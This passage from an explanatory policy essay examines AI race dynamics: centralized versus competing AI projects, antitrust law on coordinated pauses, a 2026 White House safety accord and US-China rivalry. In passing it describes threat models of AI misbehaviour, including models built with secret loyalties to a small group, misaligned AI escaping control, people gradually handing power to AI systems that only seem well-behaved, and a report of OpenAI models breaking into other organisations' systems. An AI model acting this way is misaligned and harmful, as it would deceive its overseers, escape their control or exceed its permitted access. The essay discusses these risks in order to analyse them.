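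They think it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates, and accept that a larger risk could change the answer. They had also seen no plan with strong enough checks on a single project. Forethought's later design for an allied project, which includes kill switches and divided model weights, was partly an attempt to provide those checks.

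### How AI could help a small group seize power

Davidson and Hadshar examined the danger more closely with Lukas Finnveden in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and police, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this protection. The report describes three main dangers:

- A leader could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader instead of to the law.
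- Someone could build secret loyalties into a model, which would then serve them while appearing to serve everyone.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is extremely good at planning, persuasion or hacking.

Having several developers helps most against the second and third dangers. Experts at other companies might discover a secret loyalty, and other institutions could use a competitor's model to defend themselves. It helps less against a head of state, who needs only one supplier willing to build an obedient system. But fierce competition could make secret loyalties easier to install, because an executive could use it as an excuse to skip safeguards.

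One company might also pull far ahead of the others once AI starts to improve itself. Davidson and Hadshar suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also have to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much *effective compute* as its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more calculations. If it grew tenfold a year, buyers of the weights would never be much more than a year behind. That would limit the leader's power but also keep more competitors close to the frontier.

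### More chances to fail or to succeed

A reader of the 2024 note argued that extra projects are dangerous even if nobody hurries, and compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some are misaligned AIs. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5 percent with one project, 14 percent with three and 23 percent with five.

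The argument assumes that a good AI could not protect people from a bad one. The reader thought this likely because destroying is generally easier than defending, so building a safe AI three months before someone else builds a dangerous one would not help much.

Davidson answered that one careful developer might save the rest by finding a reliable way to align AI and sharing it, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power. If each of five projects had an independent 40 percent chance of finding a reliable method, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 92 percent. The reader doubted that a company would give such a valuable discovery to its competitors.

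Both calculations depend heavily on the projects being independent, but developers use similar methods, so they may all make the same mistake or miss the same solution. Davidson thought that for the next few years, one good developer could do more good than one bad developer could do harm, but he conceded that this might reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

### Would one project be slower?

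Another reader thought the note had missed the most important effect of a single project, which would be much slower progress. Davidson and Hadshar had mentioned bureaucracy only as a reason the American lead might shrink. For someone who thinks safety researchers need more time, the slowdown could be the main benefit.

The reader's example was nuclear fusion. Many groups were working on it in the 1960s and learning quickly, but funding then went mostly to one expensive design, the tokamak, and progress became very slow. Someone else objected that fusion had to wait for better magnets and materials, so the field may have centralized because the problem was hard. The Manhattan Project is a poor counterexample to the claim that centralization slows progress. It sped up work on the atomic bomb, but hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it.

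Davidson called the reader's position reasonable but did not favour slowing things down through bureaucracy, which makes an organisation less competent at everything. A project that took six months to approve an experiment would delay its safety research as well. In Gan's model, delay reduces the danger only because safety knowledge keeps growing in the meantime.

### One body to train models, many to sell them

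Davidson also described a compromise. The most expensive stage of building a model is usually *pre-training*, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. A single "Pre-Training Project" would do all pre-training in the West and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell them.

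The companies would not race to train the largest model, and competition between them would keep prices down. The project could not sell products, charge monopoly prices or spend money on lobbying, so its managers would have less power than the managers of an ordinary national project.

The main difficulty is that developers increasingly improve models after pre-training, as they did with the first reasoning models, so companies could race to make those later improvements instead. The project would also have the newest models before anyone else, including AI agents to help with its research. A ban on misusing them would depend on the people enforcing it, and a government that wanted to misuse them might be in charge of enforcement. Davidson says the idea needs more work to show that anyone could limit the project's power.

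### What deconcentration would do to companies

A government could instead make the industry less concentrated. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman treat AI as a stack of layers that includes chips, cloud computing, models and the products built on them. A few companies dominate several of these layers, and some companies operate in more than one. Sitaraman and Narechania warned in an earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that such concentration can hamper innovation, harm users and threaten national security. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made a similar case in *Computational Power and AI* (2023).

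| Measure | What it would mean for a company | Possible effect on a race |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Google could not own both a cloud business and a frontier laboratory | Newcomers would find it easier to compete, but some laboratories would lose a rich parent |
| Non-discrimination | Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to offer computing power to all developers on the same terms | More companies could afford to enter |
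| Break-up | A court or regulator would split a dominant company into competing firms | One competitor could become several |
| Open models | A developer would publish its model weights | The leader would gain less, but nobody could recall a dangerous model |

Supporters of these measures worry mostly about present abuses of power. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, for example, lists surveillance, manipulation, damage to journalism and lost jobs. Someone who fears a race could accept all of these complaints and still oppose non-discrimination rules, because in most models that vary the number of developers, adding more increases the danger.

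Separating large technology companies from AI developers is harder to judge. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues against acting early because the ties between them are probably an efficient division of labour, in which the large companies provide money and computing power and the developers build the models. If he is right, cutting these ties would make frontier AI more expensive and probably slower to develop. People who want to slow a race might therefore favour separation for the same reason that people who want faster innovation would oppose it.

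The same disagreement affects how people see the present market. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said concentration did not seem to be a problem in AI. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes him calling it "a blessing" that at least five frontier labs kept overtaking one another. An AI safety researcher might see the same competition as evidence of a dangerous race.

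In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power. Examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. This would not require breaking up any company. It would weaken the urn argument, since a dangerous AI could do less harm in a well-defended world. But it would help only if defences improved faster than the threats, and nobody knows whether they could keep up with superintelligence. Buterin later suggested having a way to cut the world's computing power sharply for a year or two in an emergency, so support for decentralization doesn't rule out a shared limit on the speed of AI development.

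Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the choice between strict regulation and spreading AI as widely as possible. In an August 2026 post that Fortune (2026) described, he pointed out that institutions such as courts can also decentralize power. Anthropic's partial success in court against the Department of War gives his point some support, though the managers of a single national project could hardly have sued.

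### If every lab published everything at once

Spreading knowledge might slow a race even without changing the number of developers. Gan finds that if racing labs each published all their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under a common speed rule.

Suppose one of three labs does extra research that would bring its own AGI three months closer if it kept the results secret. In Gan's main scenario, finishing three months sooner is worth roughly 8.25 percent of what the lab expects to earn, mostly because the lab is more likely to win the prize. If the lab publishes the results, all three labs finish about one month sooner. The lab gains no advantage over its rivals, and getting its money a month earlier is worth only 0.25 percent. The extra research adds the same amount of danger in both cases, but publishing makes it about 33 times less rewarding, so the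 lab has much less reason to hurry.

The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 6 percent. Gan gets a higher figure, 12 percent, when the prize is awarded by lottery, regardless of who finishes first, because labs with separate frontiers still ignore most of the danger they impose on one another.

Gan describes this as an ideal case and gives three reasons why real open releases fall short:

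- Companies publish late. With a six-month delay, a lab could keep a six-month lead, which would multiply its odds against a rival by almost 1.6 in Gan's main scenario.
- Companies keep some research private, so they can still gain from getting ahead.
- Foreign competitors can read whatever American companies publish. Gan's model leaves them out.

In the model, catastrophe also means losing control of misaligned AI, so the model omits the risk that people will use published findings to build weapons. Publishing an AI model's weights differs from publishing findings, because the weights don't necessarily reveal how the developer made the model. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that anyone with the weights can cheaply train away the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

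The same article describes a kind of forced sharing, in which Chinese companies have used deceptive methods to collect answers from American models and train their own models on them. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that this had helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. American companies have responded by looking for ways to stop the copying rather than by slowing down, even though a shorter lead in theory makes winning less valuable.

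### When slowing down together is illegal

If several developers remain, they may need to agree to slow down. American antitrust law, which exists to protect competition, could make that agreement illegal.

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* how an agreement to pause could break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"), but they condemn a few kinds outright, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. If two competing AI firms agreed to hold back their new models for three months, a court might treat that as an agreement to limit output.

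Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In an earlier case, an association of engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would hurt many people who had no part in their business. But a company would have to risk years of lawsuits to find out, and if it lost, it could have to pay three times the plaintiffs' losses.

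The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Felstead considers several versions of a scheme in which a model that fails a safety test triggers a pause at every lab developing something similar:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals are free to continue |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work | More likely |
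| The labs sign an agreement with one another | High | More likely still, if it includes inspections and penalties |
| A law requires every lab to pause | Little or none | Yes, if the government enforces it |

The features that make an agreement work also help prove that it exists. For instance, a contract with fines large enough to make A and B both wait would be strong evidence for someone suing them.

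Even talking about a pause can create legal risk. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The complaint relies largely on Amodei's public call to slow down and the other leaders' supportive replies on the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but do not object to each company slowing down on its own. The lawsuit is only an accusation, and public statements of support are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract.

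Fear of such cases already discourages ordinary cooperation. Meserole said antitrust concerns had kept members of his forum from discussing how to counter the copying of their models. The government made the law less clear in late 2024, when it withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Companies can ask officials for advice about a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. Rivalry may also discourage cooperation.

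### Proposed exemptions

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including weapons, damage to infrastructure and loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of models if they first notified the Justice Department, but they would not have to wait for approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the listed risks.

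The bill follows a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. The Just Security article supports the bill and discloses that its authors' organisation advised the sponsors. It argues that guidance from federal agencies would not be enough, because it would not stop lawsuits from customers or claims under state law.

The bill's safeguards have weaknesses. Its explicit warning against price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies only to information sharing, so the main limit on agreements to delay is the rule about their purpose. The Justice Department would also keep the companies' notices secret, making it harder for a smaller competitor to find out about an agreement and challenge it.

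The government could also ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Those risks include China developing AI in a way that seriously threatens national security. An administration that cared mainly about beating China could therefore try to block a pause that A and B both wanted.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", or building defences against competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation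 and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). A company might sincerely want both because it is trapped in a race, but it might also want both to increase its profits.

Opponents of monopoly were just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In November a business lobby asked antitrust experts for their views. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that hardly any wanted Congress to pass a special exemption. Most thought existing law was adequate, perhaps with more guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for standards that reduce competition.

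Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach certain dangerous abilities, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law would also let several developers remain independent under the same limit, so the choice would not be only between one project and an unrestrained race. But he considers a law the least likely solution in the near term.

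## Do these proposals answer the charge?

A law that can punish companies for slowing down together helps keep them competing, which supports the critics' basic point. But many proposals to change such laws came from people who worry about AI risk, which seems to contradict the claim that AI safety takes competition for granted. How well the proposals answer the critics depends on whether they object to the field's explanation of the race, its remedies, or the interests that talk of a race serves.

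### Describing a race and accepting it

Carrigan complained that Tegmark explained the AI race in terms of Moloch rather than capitalism. But someone can describe a pressure without accepting it. An economist who explains why fishing boats take too many fish may then recommend a quota. Armstrong and his co-authors did something similar in 2013, when they modelled teams racing recklessly and then suggested encouraging them to merge.

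Tegmark wasn't resigned to the race either. In March 2023, two months before Carrigan's post, his Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Carrigan's objection to the word "Moloch" still partly holds, because companies would have the same owners and the same reasons to race when the pause ended.

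Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argued against the idea that AI progress is inevitable in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly. She pointed out that societies often slow technologies or leave them alone, such as nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. Her most useful example here is genetic engineering of people, which might make a country more competitive, yet countries have mostly held back without a treaty forcing them to.

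These examples show that a valuable technology can be stopped, but not that AI would be easy to stop, since no industry was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on human cloning. The essay also partly supports the critics. Grace wrote it because she thought many people in her field had barely considered slowing AI down, so the complaint was fairer before 2022 than it is now.

### Ownership and work

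Lovely goes further than Carrigan in explaining the race. He thinks companies want AGI largely because it could replace paid workers. A full answer to him would therefore have to deal with who owns AI and what happens to people who work for a living, which most proposals to limit competition don't do.

| Proposal | Who would own the leading AI | What workers would get |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The same shareholders | Perhaps some of the donations, once a company was enormously rich |
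| Sanders's tax paid in shares | The public would own half | Yearly payments, and public directors with a duty to promote worker welfare |
| National project | The government, or companies under its control | Nothing in particular |
| Licensing | The same shareholders | Nothing in particular |
| Compute cap | The same shareholders | More time before AI could do their jobs |

Even Sanders's plan does less for workers than it might seem to. A payment of about $1,000 a year would replace less than 2 percent of a $60,000 salary. The public directors would sit on the boards of AI companies, but other employers would usually decide whether to replace an accountant or a call-centre worker.

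A compute cap that prevented a catastrophe would do so whoever owned the chips, so someone whose main fear is extinction could reply that none of this matters to the proposals' purpose. That reply holds as long as the cap lasts, but owners who stand to make trillions of dollars have a strong reason to get it repealed. Money from the industry has already gone into a campaign against a legislator who sponsored a safety law. So although leaving ownership alone may make a limit on competition easier to pass, it may also make the limit harder to keep.

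There is also a serious objection to blaming capitalism. One reader of Lovely's article pointed out that the Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 spent a larger share of its national income on research and development than the United States did. It was hardly more careful, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl showed. In China today, the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities and provides some of its funding.

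Lovely replied that he expected governments to be more hesitant than companies about AGI, because they care about stability and popular support as well as growth and military strength. Another reader suggested that markets might move faster because private owners keep the profits. A planned economy could in theory spend a fifth of its income on computers, but the officials who ordered this would gain little from it personally. The objector accepted that capitalism probably speeds up AI, but thought the difference was too small to make economic systems the main thing to change.

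The Soviet examples show that public ownership isn't enough to make a country careful. But the weapons programmes were part of a contest with the United States, so they are better evidence about rivalry between states than about ownership. They don't show what a government without a powerful rival would do with AI, or how fast AI would have advanced if nobody could profit from it.

### What the field proposed

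O'Sullivan and similar critics object mainly to the field's remedies, which they think help individual companies look responsible while the race continues. Two proposals count against the broadest form of this complaint. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, published the windfall clause in 2020, and MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a treaty to cap training compute in 2025. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did as much as anyone to create the field, so these proposals came from inside it.

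The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked the Trump administration to have antitrust agencies prevent AI development from consolidating under "a small handful of tech monopolies". Other people in AI safety want to merge the leading developers. The two sides disagree about which market structure is safer, which they would have no reason to do if they thought of market structure as a fact of nature.

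However, a list of proposals can't show how much of the field's money and work went into them. To find out, someone would have to sort grants, jobs and papers by whether they aimed to change the market or to make individual developers safer. People would disagree about how to sort some of them, because a test for dangerous abilities, for example, could support either a company's own safety policy or a licensing law.

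A few signs favour the critics. The AI Futures Project developed its ideas for pacing American companies in about a week, and Forethought doesn't plan to develop most of its work on an international project any further. By contrast, companies had written enough safety frameworks by 2025 for Stelling and colleagues to assess 12. MIRI's long and detailed treaty is evidence against the critics. These examples don't cover the whole field, and the number of company frameworks partly reflects what companies were willing to accept.

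### What the White House adopted

By September 2026, politicians and companies had several years' worth of structural proposals to choose from. On the 29th, Trump and the heads of five AI developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains none of these proposals. It asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats.
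2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, although it leaves open turning the four layers into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord is one page long and that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start".

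Gan argues that the accord would not slow the race in his model. The accord leaves the prize and the advantage of a head start unchanged, so each lab would gain as much as before by speeding up.

Audits might still reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety work or making that work more effective. The table shows what would happen to three racing labs in Gan's main scenario.

| Effect of the accord | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
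|---|---|---|
| No effect on safety work | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| Labs double their safety spending to 10% of computing power | 59% | 67.5% |
| Labs raise their safety spending to 25% | 75% | 54% |
| For comparison, a common speed rule with no extra safety work | 0.06% | 6% |

In the second row, the probability would have fallen to 63 percent if the labs had kept their old speed. But better safety research makes speed less dangerous, so the labs speed up, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, because each lab would still choose its own speed.

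An audit could also slow a single company directly, an effect Gan's model leaves out. If the auditor found a serious fault, the board's committee might delay the company's new AI model. But its rivals could continue, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish audit results, so customers might never learn which company had been careless.

The accord is therefore almost exactly the kind of remedy that O'Sullivan criticises, but it is weaker evidence of what people in AI safety wanted. It shows what this president and these six companies could agree on, and many safety researchers had been asking for much more. Even the companies had asked for permission to slow down together, but the Trump administration dismissed the request, as Law360 reported.

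The companies' other news that day shows how strong the commercial pressure remained. OpenAI announced products designed to act more independently, while the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. According to Basu, Anthropic described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion in a leaked prospectus for its share sale, and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to tell investors about serious risks, so the warning isn't necessarily hypocritical, but the prospectus is a clear example of a company expecting to profit from a race it considers dangerous.

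Altman said OpenAI would put off its own sale of shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". If he meant that the sale would make those decisions harder, he was agreeing with the critics that ownership affects how carefully a company behaves. OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

### The race between countries

No Chinese company signed the accord, and many structural proposals also leave China out. A national project would end rivalry between American companies, but its best-known supporters justify it partly by the need to beat China. Belfield's partnership with allies would deliberately keep China behind. A licensing law or a public shareholding in American companies would leave the contest between the United States and China largely unchanged. The critics could fairly say that such plans no longer treat competition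 between companies as fixed but still treat competition between countries that way.

This matters most to people who think the story of a race with China benefits those who tell it. If they are right, a national project justified by that story could give the people telling it public money and emergency powers. But the criticism doesn't apply to MIRI's treaty, Katzke and Futerman's recommendations or the plan for a MAGIC laboratory, which all assume that the United States and China could agree to stop competing.

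Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the race between countries in *Against racing to AGI* while sharing most of the field's other assumptions. They say that people who want their country to race usually believe four things:

- AGI is technically possible soon.
- A country that controls AGI when its rivals don't could dominate the world.
- National security depends on which country gets that power.
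- Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

They first accept all four and argue that racing would still be against a country's interests, because the winner would face many of the same dangers as the loser. The AGI might escape control, or a small group might seize it. A frightened rival might start a war to stop the project. Rapid change might make institutions fail one after another, or lead people to gradually hand over power to AI systems that seemed to behave well. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who thinks AI takeover is science fiction still has to answer the argument about war.

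They then question the second and fourth beliefs. Their doubts about the fourth are especially important because a country can affect whether its rival races. They illustrate the racers' view with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is always better if the rival's choice is fixed. But suppose the rival will certainly race if it sees the first country racing, and will hold back with probability q if it sees the first country holding back. Racing is then worth 2 and holding back is worth 3 × q, so even with the racers' own payoffs, a country should hold back if q is more than two-thirds.

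That result depends on the rival being able to see what the other country is doing, so it wouldn't apply to secret projects. *Against racing to AGI* also allows that racing might be justified if an opponent were certain to race, but considers such certainty implausible. It favors trying to influence the opponent through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence.

Arbel and Tokson (*The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026) reject the idea of a race more completely. They argue that military AI, unlike the contest to put a person on the Moon, has no finish line. The only lasting way to win would be to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They think politicians who want this should say so, and most people who talk about "winning" presumably don't want it.

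Their other main argument is that knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. Rivals still learned that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Anthropic says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A country that speeds up its own AI development may therefore speed up its rival's as well.

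If Arbel and Tokson are right about leaks, a national project would have little time to spend on safety before China caught up, which undermines one of the main arguments for it. A country would also lose less by pausing, since its lead wouldn't have lasted long. But they acknowledge that some leads last. Countries have kept their advantages in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because those depend on factories and practical skill that are hard to copy. AI also depends partly on advanced chip-making machines.

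A short lead can also matter a lot if progress is fast. Suppose China always stays six months behind. If AI's abilities on some scale double every 12 months, American models are about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones. If they double every three months, American models are four times as capable. Arbel and Tokson expect self-improving AI to run into limits on chips and electricity before it gives anyone a permanent advantage. That is possible, but AI had already begun to speed up AI research by late 2026, so it isn't safe to assume that the limits will arrive in time.

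In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks whether a country helps itself by removing safety rules. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three false promises: a lasting lead, faster innovation and better national security. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. On security, he argues that deregulation makes it easier for hostile groups to get dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons. He thinks the policy survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories.

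His argument is useful against people who oppose every safety rule because of China, since showing that China is a serious competitor isn't enough to answer it. It gives less support to the strongest structural proposals. Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. If AI safety rules have similarly small effects, a country can adopt them without falling behind, but they won't slow the race much either. A compute cap is meant to slow developers down, so its supporters need either an agreement with China or a reason to accept a smaller lead.

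Neither government has consistently acted as if it were in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues note that AI development lacks the secrecy and tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its chip restrictions, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. This may only reflect effective lobbying by Nvidia, and a government can sell chips to a rival while hoping to beat it. Still, loosening the restrictions would be odd if the United States believed its survival depended on reaching AGI first.

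Talk of a race could still push both countries into one. To help avoid that, Rendall and colleagues suggest joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if the two countries couldn't agree on limits. Such research wouldn't end the race, but whoever built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, October 2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for cooperation, despite progress at his summit with Xi.
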